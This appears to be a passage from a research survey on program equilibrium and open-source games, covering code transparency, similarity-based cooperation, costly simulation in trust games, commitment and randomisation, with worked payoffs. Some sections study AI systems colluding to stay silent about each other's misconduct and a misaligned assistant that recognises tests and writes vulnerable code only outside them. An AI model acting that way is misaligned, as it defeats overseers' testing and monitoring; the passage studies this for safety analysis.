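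The reply has two weaknesses. First, DefectBot still earns more than DupocBot against programs that cooperate unconditionally, so a player who expects to meet many of them has a reason to defect. PrudentBot would remove that reason, if its bounded version works. Second, searching for proofs or running simulations uses resources. If this lowers DupocBot's payoff even slightly, a DupocBot in a population of DefectBots does slightly worse than they do.

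Duclaux and colleagues simulated how a population of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot, would evolve under the same payoffs as here. They drew the starting shares at random and let each program's share grow when it earned more than the average. Every simulated population reached full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. In a larger library of ten programs, 97.5 per cent did. DupocBot appears to be central to this result. In every fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight-program game, each player submits DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria. Several programs in the library can invade a population of CooperateBots, but none earns more against DupocBot than DupocBot earns against itself.

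The simulation supports the claim that cooperation is easy to reach once programs like DupocBot are in circulation. It is weaker evidence that such programs would come into circulation, because the researchers chose the library, the random starting shares gave every program a substantial presence, and the payoffs included no penalty for searching. A market where nearly everyone already runs something like DefectBot, and where reading a rival's code takes substantial resources, would start much closer to the bad equilibrium than these populations did.

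## Theory of partial and noisy transparency

Agents can rarely read each other's complete code. Duclaux and colleagues give two examples of the partial information they may have instead. A company may let outsiders query its model without showing them its internal workings, or two agents may know little more than that the same company built them both. Such information supports cooperation only if it lets one agent's program react to what the other's does. In the prisoner's dilemma used so far, cooperating costs a player 1, and the other player's cooperation gives it 3. A player who cooperates less often therefore gains, unless the other's cooperation falls by at least a third as much. This ratio of one third appears in several quite different models of partial transparency.

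### Programs that act on beliefs

Duclaux and colleagues change only the input that programs receive in the program game. Instead of the opponent's text, a program receives a belief about it, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent could have submitted. A fixed rule, the transparency map τ, determines the belief. If the opponent submits program π, the player's program receives τ(π). Under full disclosure, τ(π) assigns probability 1 to π. If τ(π) is the same for every π, the program learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the base game. Querying a model from outside, or knowing who developed it, provides partial transparency.

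Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every map, as under full disclosure. Transparency can add new equilibrium outcomes, but it cannot remove any of the base game's pure-strategy equilibria.

### Changes the other player cannot detect

Some information about players' programs does not change the outcomes of the game. Duclaux and colleagues define a player as having undetectable deviations if it can always switch to a program that takes any action the player wants and leaves the opponent's belief unchanged. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the program game has the same outcomes as the base game, as long as players do not randomize over programs or actions.

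To prove this, suppose two programs form an equilibrium, but the row player's action is not its best reply to the column player's action. The row player can then submit a program that takes the better action and produces the same belief. The column player's program receives the same input, so it takes the same action as before. The row player therefore gains, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to the column player, so each action must be a best reply to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. In the stag hunt, it leaves both equilibria, and the hunters are no better off than they were without disclosure.

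A signal can reveal a lot about a program's identity without helping anyone predict whether it will cooperate. Suppose there are eight possible programs in four pairs. The two programs in each pair look alike, but one always cooperates and the other always defects. A signal that identifies the pair cuts the candidates from eight to two but doesn't help predict what the program will do. A signal with only two values, "cooperates with me" and "defects against me", would reveal less about the program's identity but be far more useful for predicting its behavior.

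Duclaux and colleagues use black-box testing as their practical example. A tester runs the other player's program on a set of inputs and observes the results. The owner can change the program's behaviour on any other input without affecting those results. Passing any number of tests is therefore no evidence that the program will behave well in the real interaction if its input there was not among those tested. Testing can deter cheating only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test. The sandbox model of Kovařík and colleagues assumed that it cannot. Duclaux and colleagues connect this condition to evaluation awareness, the ability of some AI systems to recognise that someone is testing them.

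### Thresholds in a computed experiment

To find out how much transparency is enough, Duclaux and colleagues returned to their library of eight programs and gave each one a belief about which program it was facing, instead of the opponent's code. Each program works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with, adds up their probabilities, and cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold α, called caution. Even DupocBot becomes exploitable under this rule, because its belief may assign high probability to cooperative programs when the real opponent is a defector.

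The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measure resemblance in two ways. Behavioural signals are based on the number of opponents in the library against which two programs act differently. Syntactic signals are based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code.

For example, DupocBot would cooperate with three of the eight programs: itself, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. With no information, each program has probability 1/8, so the three have a total probability of 3/8 and DupocBot defects at any caution level above that. Now suppose that DupocBot faces a copy of itself, and that each difference in behaviour halves a program's weight. DupocBot then has probability 1/2, and the three programs that most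 resemble it have probability 1/8 each. Of those three, it would cooperate only with TitForTatBot. The other four programs, including CooperateBot, share the remaining 1/8. The programs DupocBot would cooperate with now have a total probability of 0.64, so it cooperates with its copy at a caution level of 0.6 but not at 0.7.

The transparency level t is the average share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits, so a signal with t = 0.48 supplies about 1.44 bits. Duclaux and colleagues varied t from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and combined each value with each of nine caution levels. For each combination, they asked which equilibria existed and which of them a population would reach.

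For the first question, they treated the eight programs as actions in an eight-by-eight payoff table. An algorithm listed a finite set of extreme equilibria, from which one can construct all the others. At full transparency there are 21 extreme equilibria. The players always cooperate in 16 of them and always defect in four. In the remaining one, each player picks at random among three programs, both cooperate with probability 11/18, and each gets 1.5 on average.

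For the second question, they used the same evolutionary simulation as under full disclosure. Under its rule, replicator dynamics, each program's share grows at a rate equal to its average payoff minus the population's average. In a population of half DupocBots and half DefectBots, for example, DupocBot averages 1 and DefectBot 0, so the population average is 0.5. DupocBot's share therefore initially grows at a rate of 50 per cent, and DefectBot's shrinks at the same rate. In 955 of the 1,000 populations simulated at full transparency, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together, and DupocBot's final share was at least 15 per cent in every run.

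With partial transparency, cooperation appears abruptly. At a caution level of 0.8 with behavioural signals, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution | Threshold, behavioural signals | Threshold, syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
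| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, the populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals, where the populations cycled without settling and both players cooperated about 20 per cent of the time. The threshold is lower for syntactic signals than for behavioural signals at caution levels up to 0.7, but higher at 0.8 and 0.9.

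Caution 1 requires full transparency because of how Duclaux and colleagues built the signals. A program with caution 1 defects if it assigns any probability to an opponent it would defect against, and their signals leave every possible opponent with some probability until transparency is complete. A signal that ruled out all the defectors without identifying the opponent's program would let even the most cautious program cooperate at a lower t.

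The other thresholds are no more general, because they come from one game and a small library that the researchers chose, in which all the programs are equally cautious. The thresholds in the table also assume that DupocBot does not find the proofs it needs against two of the other programs. Whether it does depends on the same unsolved problem about short proofs that left PrudentBot's behaviour open. If DupocBot does find these proofs, players can still sustain full cooperation at high transparency. At the higher caution levels, however, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

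This matters because Duclaux and colleagues mainly want to prevent cooperation. Suppose an operator asks two AI systems to report each other's misconduct, and each does better by reporting. Mutual silence is then the cooperative outcome of a prisoner's dilemma, but for the operator it is collusion. The operator might try to prevent it by limiting what the systems can learn about each other. If cooperative equilibria also exist at low transparency, the operator could reduce transparency and still get collusion.

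### Cooperating with similar programs

A program may be able to cooperate safely if it knows only how different it is from the other player's program. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who submit programs that see only a single number measuring this difference, usually with some random error. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might be able to see that their developers used the same code base.

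In their main example, each program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most a threshold its owner chooses. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, drawn separately for each program and spread evenly between 0 and 1. If both owners choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both programs always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount δ. Its program now observes a difference that is larger by δ and compares it with a threshold that is lower by δ, so it defects with probability 2δ. The other program observes the same larger difference with an unchanged threshold, so it defects with probability δ. The deviating player gains 2δ by cooperating less and loses 3δ because the other cooperates less, so it is worse off by δ. The other program's cooperation falls by half as much as the deviating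 player's, which is more than the one third required.

Every shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, the programs cooperate half the time. In other equilibria, both always defect. More noise does no harm in this example, because the players can raise their thresholds to match. The shape of the noise can matter, though. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also consider noise with a single peak, such as the normal distribution, in a game where the other player's cooperation is worth 2 instead of 3. They prove that the shared threshold then cannot exceed the most likely value of the noise, so with normal noise the two programs cooperate at most half the time.

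They also prove a folk theorem that, with a suitable measure of difference, the players can sustain any outcome that gives both more than their security level. The measure can simply be 0 if both players submitted the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, which amounts to Tennenholtz's construction with someone else comparing the programs. The information an agent receives can therefore be tiny, but whoever computes the measure may have to inspect both programs completely, and the agents must be able to trust the result.

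More natural measures of difference rule out very unequal outcomes. With full code disclosure, the prisoner's dilemma had an equilibrium in which one player got 0 and the other got 8/3. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove that no equilibrium that is best for the players can be this unequal if three conditions hold: the measure treats the players alike, no program looks closer to another than an exact copy does, and a program can look very different without restricting how it acts. Their result covers symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from the two actions, as in this prisoner's dilemma. The main idea is that a player who gets less than the other could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. This removes much of the problem of equilibrium selection, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

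One experiment tested whether learning agents would find these equilibria by training neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma. Each action is a mathematical function, and players can cooperate to any degree. Each player gets −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The networks observed a noisy measure of how different they were and took turns adjusting to do better against the other's current version.

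In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26. A network gains from cooperating with similar networks only if the other network already does the same, and neither is likely to start by chance. The researchers therefore trained each network beforehand to do well both against a copy of itself and against randomly generated opponents. After this, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation, and the two players' payoffs typically differed by about 0.04.

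The experiment shows that such equilibria can survive further selfish training, but also that they are fragile. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, then quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues add that practising against random opponents may not prepare a network for a trained opponent that tries to exploit it.

### Coupled parameters

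Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with numbers that players can adjust gradually, as they would when training a neural network. In the simplest version, player i chooses a parameter θᵢ and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ),

where θⱼ is the other player's parameter and σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's parameter. With γ = 0, neither can see the other's parameter and the game is an ordinary one. The coupling belongs to the rules of the game, so a player cannot switch off its own responsiveness.

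Suppose both parameters start near 0, so that each player cooperates about half the time, and each player keeps adjusting its own parameter in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Todorov and colleagues prove that the players move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S),

and towards defection if it is smaller, provided that the denominator is positive. In the prisoner's dilemma used here,

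γ* = (3 + 0 − 2 + 1)/(2 + 3 − 0 + 1) = 2/6 = 1/3.

The reason is the same as before. A small increase in a player's parameter raises its own probability of cooperating by some amount and the other's by γ times that amount. The first effect costs 1 per unit and the second is worth 3, so the player gains if 3γ is greater than 1. For the stag hunt,

γ* = (2 + 1 − 3 − 0)/(3 + 2 − 1 − 0) = 0,

so any positive coupling is enough to tip players towards the stag. The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. Todorov and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives 3/7, and a harsher one that gives 5/7. Their simulations switched from defection to cooperation very close to the predicted values.

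The threshold describes only the direction in which learning starts, and a player may still gain from a large deviation later. Suppose parameters can range from −5 to 5, γ is 0.7, and both players have reached 5, where they almost always cooperate. If one drops to −5, its own probability of cooperating falls to σ(−5 + 3.5), or about 0.18, while the other's falls only to σ(5 − 3.5), or about 0.82. With the payoffs used here, the deviator gets 3 × 0.82 − 0.18, or about 2.3, instead of 2. Todorov and colleagues, using their own payoffs, also found that full cooperation failed their equilibrium test at γ = 0.7, but it passed at γ = 1.5.

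In a further experiment, small neural networks learned the coupling together with the players' parameters. Networks that started with a coupling of 1.5 kept cooperating, but those that started with no sensitivity to either player's parameter did not reliably find a cooperative coupling. There were only five runs of each kind, but the failure resembles that of the networks without preparation in the similarity experiment. In both experiments, selfish learning could maintain a useful response to the other player but did not reliably discover one.

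### Players who expect the other to notice

In the models so far, some mechanism makes one player's behaviour depend on the other's program. A player may also cooperate just because it believes that the other would react. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if they believe that switching strategies might lead the other player to switch too. Ordinary game theory assumes that players are opaque, meaning that one player's switch doesn't affect anyone else's choice. Halpern and Pass characterise the strategies that translucent players can choose when everyone is rational, each player believes that the others would stay rational even if that player switched, and so on through all higher levels of belief. They find that such players may reach much better outcomes than opaque ones.

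*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses the idea to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. Someone who plans to defect may worry, for example, that the other player will sense their guilt. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate but thinks that, with probability q, the other would notice a switch to defection and defect as well. Defecting then yields 3(1 − q) on average and cooperating yields 2, so cooperating is better if q is more than 1/3. Capraro and Halpern show that translucency reproduces many patterns in human behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. The explanation requires only that people believe they might give themselves away. If that belief is false, an opponent who knows this can exploit them.

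*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that know how alike they are. In its model, an agent that considers switching strategies expects the other to make the same switch with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. Two agents are in equilibrium if neither expects to gain by switching. With b = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With b = 1, the agents act as exact copies and choose whatever strategy is best if both follow it.

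In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that switches from mutual defection to cooperation expects 2b − (1 − b), or 3b − 1, which is positive once b exceeds 1/3. Above that level, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and mutual defection is not. This is a stronger result than in the program game, where mutual defection is always an equilibrium, but it depends on the more disputed assumption that the agent reasons as evidential decision theory recommends. An agent that follows causal decision theory would defect at any b. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the choices of the people who submit the programs, since those people face an ordinary game.

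The effect also weakens in larger groups. Kundu and colleagues compare an equilibrium of a symmetric n-player game with the best outcome in which all players act alike. They prove that the payoff gap is at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ times the range between a player's highest and lowest payoffs. For b = 0.9, this limit is 10 per cent of the range with two players and 61 per cent with ten. The similarity also has to be real, but some language models in their experiments responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent may therefore cooperate because of a number that carries no information about its opponent.

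### Noise in observing a commitment

Noise can be more harmful when an agent uses a simple commitment to influence someone who decides later. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in observing the first player's choice removes the advantage of committing first. To see why, suppose the column player in the trust game first binds itself to honour or abuse trust, and the row player then sees a signal of this choice that is correct 99 per cent of the time. If the signal were perfect, a commitment to honour trust would give both players a payoff of 1.

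With the noisy signal, no equilibrium of this kind exists. If the column player is certain to honour trust, the row player knows that any signal of abuse must be an error, so it trusts regardless of the signal. But then the column player can commit to abuse and get 2. The row player foresees this and withholds trust, so both get 0, as they would without commitment.

*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, a reply to Bagwell, shows that his conclusion depends on players making definite choices. If they can also choose at random, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation, provided the noise is small. The trust game also has such an equilibrium, in which the column player honours trust with probability 0.99. The row player always trusts after a signal of honour and about 49 per cent of the time after a signal of abuse. A signal of abuse is equally likely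 to be true or false, so the row player is indifferent between trusting and not trusting when it sees one. The column player gets about 0.995 whether it honours or abuses, and the row player gets 0.98. The commitment keeps nearly all its value because the signal now gives the row player information about what the column player chose.

Letting the observer improve the signal can also help. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies a contest in which the second player can pay for a more precise signal of the first player's action. Pelosse proves that there is an equilibrium with random choices in which the commitment keeps its full value.

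Bagwell's prediction also did poorly in the laboratory. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller had people play four versions of a game similar to his, with signals of different quality. They found no support for his result among experienced players. This suggests that people do not ignore a fairly reliable signal merely because ignoring it is part of one equilibrium, though it does not show how software agents would behave.

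An AI agent can also commit to its response. If the row player visibly commits to trusting only after a signal of honour, the column player gets 0.99 by honouring and 0.02 by abusing. The row player needs this commitment because, once it expects honour, acting on a false signal of abuse lowers its payoff by 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that sees a bad signal responds by defecting, which raises its owner's payoff whatever the other player does, so the owner has no reason to ignore the signal even when it is probably a false alarm.

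## Theory of trust, coordination, chicken and zero-sum games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so each needs assurance about the other. The obstacle is different in trust games, stag hunts, chicken and matching pennies, so it matters which player can read the other. Suppose the column player binds itself to an action, and the row player sees this before choosing, without giving up any payoff to do so. The table gives the equilibrium payoffs with and without this commitment, with the row player's first.

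| Game | No commitment | Column player visibly bound |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 3, 3 or 1.5, 1.5 or 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| Chicken | −1, 1 or 1, −1 or −0.2, −0.2 | −1, 1 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

When one player can read the other's code, both gain in the trust game and neither can lose in the stag hunt. In chicken, the readable player gets its best outcome and the reader gets its worst equilibrium payoff. In matching pennies, the reader wins every round. These results assume that reading the code takes no effort and reveals the exact action. In practice, reading takes some effort, and the code may choose its action at random, in a way the reader cannot predict.

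### Paying to check a trustee

In Kovařík and colleagues' version of the trust game, the trustor (row player) can give up c of its payoff to simulate the program of the trustee (column player). After simulating, the trustor trusts the trustee only if the simulation shows that the trustee will honour that trust.

| Trust game with simulation | Honour | Abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
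| Do not trust | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate | 1 − c, 1 | −c, 0 |

The trustor cannot simulate the trustee every time in equilibrium. If it did, the trustee would always honour the trust, so the trustor would save the fee by trusting blindly, and the trustee would then start to abuse that trust. For any fee below 1/2, there is an equilibrium in which both players randomise.

Suppose the trustee honours trust with probability h. Blind trust pays the trustor h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1 on average, and simulating for a fee c pays h − c. Both pay 1 − 2c when h = 1 − c. Now suppose the trustor simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly. Honouring trust pays the trustee 1. Abusing it pays 2 if the trustor does not simulate and 0 if it does, for an average of 2(1 − s), so the trustee is indifferent when s = 1/2. The payoffs therefore rise from (0, 0) to (1 − 2c, 1). If the fee is above 1/2,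 the trustor expects a loss and does better to keep its money.

At a fee of 0.1, the trustee honours the trust 90 per cent of the time and the trustor gets 0.8, which is 0.2 less than the full gain from cooperation. The trustor pays the fee in half of the encounters, which accounts for only 0.05 of the shortfall. Abuse accounts for the other 0.15. In 5 per cent of encounters the trustee takes the money of a trustor who did not look, and in another 5 per cent the trustor detects the abuse and there is no deal.

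The trustor simulates half the time whatever the fee, but a lower fee leads the trustee to honour trust more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Except at a finite number of fees where the equilibrium jumps, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the fee changes, while the other player's strategy changes linearly. The simulator's strategy stays constant because it has to keep the other player indifferent, and the fee does not affect the other player's payoffs.

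In the example of Alice and the AI money manager, Alice stands to gain $25,000 if the AI is honest and lose $100,000 if it is dishonest. Simulating the AI costs her $7,000. The company sends a dishonest AI 7 per cent of the time, and Alice simulates in five cases out of six. Her expected gain is $16,250 and the company's is $25,000. Without simulation, both would get nothing.

The result covers a broad class of games that Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could visibly commit to its best choice of action. If the fee is low enough and the simulator never has to choose between equally good replies, at least one equilibrium with simulation is better for both players than any equilibrium without it.

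The bad equilibrium still exists, however, because the trustor gains nothing by simulating a trustee who always abuses trust, and the trustee has no reason to change if the trustor never trusts. Only a subsidy removes this equilibrium, because a trustor who is paid to simulate will always do so. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* suggests that the trustee probably could not solve the problem by paying the trustor to simulate, since the trustor would be tempted to keep part of the money and put less effort into the analysis.

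Observation costs reduce the value of commitment more in other games. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show that in many standard games, including one in which a firm commits to its output before its rival does, even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* reports that commitment also loses all its value in contests where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort but not how effective it was. The same would happen in the trust game if players could not randomize, since nobody pays to learn what they already know. But the trustee sometimes abuses trust, which keeps the information worth buying. Morgan and Vardy add that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes, as in a common model of imperfectly rational choice.

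### When simulation hurts

Simulation can leave both players worse off. Kovařík and colleagues describe two partners who could each earn 100 from a joint project. The second partner would put the proceeds in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the first partner guesses the password, it gets 200 and the second gets −10. If it guesses wrong, it goes to prison, with a payoff of −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so the first partner does not guess, and the project goes ahead. If the first partner could easily simulate the second, it could predict the password and steal the money. The second partner foresees this and refuses to take part, so neither earns the 100.

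The ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it, even when simulation is free and optional. In the game below, the column player does better with Left whatever the row player does. The row player therefore responds with Down, which gives payoffs of 2 and 1.

| Commitment game | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the row player simulates and plays its best reply, it in effect lets the column player move first. The column player can then get 2 by choosing Right, because the row player answers with Up, and the row player's payoff falls from 2 to 1. The old equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it disappears if somebody subsidises simulation.

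Kovařík and colleagues construct a game that is unfair to the simulator if it never simulates and unfair to the other player if it always does. Either player can opt out, so they deal with each other only if the cost of simulation is above zero but not too high.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that deciding whether simulation will help is computationally hard for arbitrary games. Every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game. They also find that the difficulty comes mostly from coincidences in the payoffs. If the payoffs contain no ties and simulation takes few resources, an algorithm can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

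### Trustees that toss coins

So far, simulation has revealed the program's exact action. But if the program uses randomness that the simulator cannot predict, the simulator learns only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that simulation is then useless in the plain trust game.

With the payoffs used here, a trustor who has simulated will trust any program that honours at least half the time. When trusted, a program that honours with probability q gives the trustee an expected payoff of 2 − q, so the trustee gains by lowering q to 1/2, whether the trustor simulates or trusts blindly. But at q = 1/2, trusting is worth nothing to the trustor on average, so simulating leaves it with an expected payoff of −c. The trustor therefore stops simulating, the trustee then has no reason to honour at all, and both get 0 again.

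The same paper proves that this kind of simulation cannot create an equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, provided the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both. The simulated player can adjust its program until the simulator gets no more than its security level, so the simulator has no reason to pay a fee to simulate.

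Simulation becomes useful again if the trustor can choose how much to trust. In the paper's example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob earn $20,000 each, and if it defects, it steals the whole sum. She can also choose a safer arrangement that earns them $10,000 each but exposes only $25,000 to theft. The robot cannot tell which she has chosen. If Alice simulates the robot and finds that it cooperates less than about 88 per cent of the time, she does better with the safer arrangement. Her switch would cut Bob's expected income from about $29,400 to $11,800, so he has no incentive to let the robot's cooperation rate fall below 88 per cent.

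If simulating costs $2,000, Bob sends the 88 per cent robot in 92 per cent of cases and a robot that always steals in the remaining 8 per cent. Alice simulates in about 31 per cent of cases and otherwise uses the safer arrangement. She expects to gain about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200. Both would get nothing if she walked away.

Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem. The second partner's program can draw the password at random when it opens the account, so a simulation that cannot reproduce the draw does not reveal the password. In some games, therefore, the weaker form of simulation makes both players better off, while exact prediction does not.

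### Trustees that recognise a test

All these results assume that a program behaves the same in a simulation as in the real interaction. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines this assumption with the example of a company that tests an AI coding assistant. The company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned and runs 1,000 tests.

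Suppose a misaligned assistant would write vulnerable code at random in 1 per cent of tasks. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so a clean record would cut the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant can recognise tests, it can write secure code in all of them and vulnerable code afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants would then both be certain to pass, so a clean record would leave the odds even.

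In the trust game, such a trustee would honour trust in every simulation and abuse it in every real encounter, so the trustor would learn nothing from simulating. Software can behave this way without reasoning. The same paper gives the example of Volkswagen diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode during them.

### Stag hunts and other coordination problems

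In the stag hunt, a plain commitment by one player is enough to get both to cooperate. If the row player visibly commits to hunting the stag, the column player gets 3 for joining in and 2 for taking the hare, so it joins in and both get 3. The commitment needs no condition because the column player has no reason to exploit it. The row player needs to know only the column player's payoffs.

The commitment also removes the bad equilibrium, in which both hunt hare, while simultaneous code disclosure leaves it in place. If one hunter visibly commits to the stag first, the other's best reply is to hunt stag too. Simulation has the same effect if the simulator always uses it, because the simulated hunter then knows that its choice will be matched. Kovařík and colleagues note this for subsidised simulation.

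Commitment can help even if the other hunter often fails to see it. Suppose both hunters would otherwise take the hare, and the column player notices the row player's commitment with probability v. Committing to the stag then gives the row player an expected payoff of 3v, which exceeds the hare's payoff of 1 if v is above 1/3. Similarly, Todorov and colleagues found that any positive coupling was enough to tip learning agents with linked parameters towards the stag.

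Coordination gets harder when the players disagree about where to meet. Kovařík and colleagues use the example of two friends choosing among the cafés of Paris. With two cafés, each friend might value meeting at their favourite at 2, meeting at the other's favourite at 1, and not meeting at 0. In the equilibrium where both choose independently at random, they meet less than half the time and get 2/3 each on average. If one friend commits to their favourite café, that friend gets 2 and the other gets 1. Both do better than by choosing at random, but the friend who commits gains more.

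Reading the other player's program also helps in these games, and it favours the player whose program is read. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* proves that simulation that takes few resources adds equilibria that are better for both players than choosing at random. Simulation also helps when players need both coordination and trust, for example when they must first agree on a project and one of them could then cheat. In some of these games, both players stay out in the only equilibrium without simulation, and simulation makes a profitable joint project possible.

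### Chicken

In chicken, a driver who visibly commits to driving on gets 1, because the other driver would rather yield (−1) than crash (−5). The commitment prevents the crashes that can happen in the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random and get −0.2 on average. But the driver who yields is worse off than in that equilibrium, unlike the friend who goes to the less convenient café.

In chicken, the ability to read the other player's program is a handicap. Suppose the row player submits a program that predicts what the column player's program will do and chooses the best reply. The column player knows this and submits a program that always drives on. The row player's program predicts this correctly and yields. The row player would have done better if everyone had known that its program could not read the other's, because the two players would then have been in the same position.

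In certain games, being all-knowing puts a player at a disadvantage if the other player knows about it. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) credits Steven Brams with naming this the paradox of omniscience. *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* considers all 78 structurally different two-by-two games in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. In chicken and five others, the predicted player gets its best outcome and the predictor gets an inferior one. This happens only because one player can predict the other's choice and the other knows it.

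A forum post, *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches the same result from the agents' point of view. Agent A reasons that B will predict its move, and will defect if A cooperates and cooperate if A defects. So A defects and B cooperates. A reply points out that the game is actually chicken, because in a prisoner's dilemma B would defect whatever it predicted.

The player that reads the other's code could protect itself by committing to a response in advance. Suppose its program yields only to programs that yield, and the other owner knows this before submitting a program. A program that always drives on will then crash and earn −5, while one that yields will earn 0. But if the other side has already committed to driving on, the code reader's commitment only ensures the crash. Kovařík and colleagues rule out such threats by assuming that a simulator always takes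 its best reply, and they acknowledge that this assumption limits how widely their results apply.

Suppose two drivers in a game of chicken each decide whether to commit to driving on or to wait, without seeing the other's decision. If both commit, they crash. If only one commits, that driver gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both wait, they play ordinary chicken, choosing at random, and get an average of −0.2 each.

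| Race to commit | Bind | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| Wait | −1, 1 | −0.2, −0.2 |

The choice of whether to commit is itself a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each commits with probability 3/13 and gets −5/13, or about −0.38. They crash in one encounter out of 13, compared with one in 25 when nobody can commit. The power to commit therefore makes both drivers worse off if neither can see whether the other has used it. A driver that always checks first and yields to a committed opponent avoids the crash, but it loses to every driver that doesn't check. Two sides dividing a sum of money face a similar race to commit to the division each prefers.

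### Zero-sum games and private randomness

If the column player's program in matching pennies is deterministic and the row player can read it, the column player loses 1 every round instead of breaking even. Reading the program is therefore worth up to 1 per round to the row player.

Private randomness removes the reader's advantage. If the column player's program tosses a fair coin when it runs, and nobody can predict the result, a reader learns only that heads and tails are equally likely and wins half the time. The coin must be fair because a reader who always plays heads against a program that shows heads 60 per cent of the time wins 0.2 per round on average.

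The timing of a program's random choice also matters. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob submits a robot that picks one of the three moves at random during play, Alice learns nothing useful from reading its code. If he instead picks a move at random beforehand and submits a robot that always plays it, each move is still equally likely, but Alice can read the robot's code and beat it. Similarly, a program cannot hide its choices with a pseudorandom number generator if the disclosed code includes the starting number, because a reader can run the same generator.

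The loss can be much larger in games that favour the player who hides. Kovařík and colleagues describe one where two players each pick a number from 1 to N. If the numbers match, the second player pays the first 1; otherwise the first pays the second 1. With ten numbers, the second player expects to win 0.8 per round. If the first player can predict the exact number, the second loses 1 per round instead. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any zero-sum game, the possibility of simulation never lowers the simulator's equilibrium payoff and never raises the simulated player's. A player in such a game therefore gains nothing from being readable, and the best it can do is randomise so well that being read does not lower its payoff.

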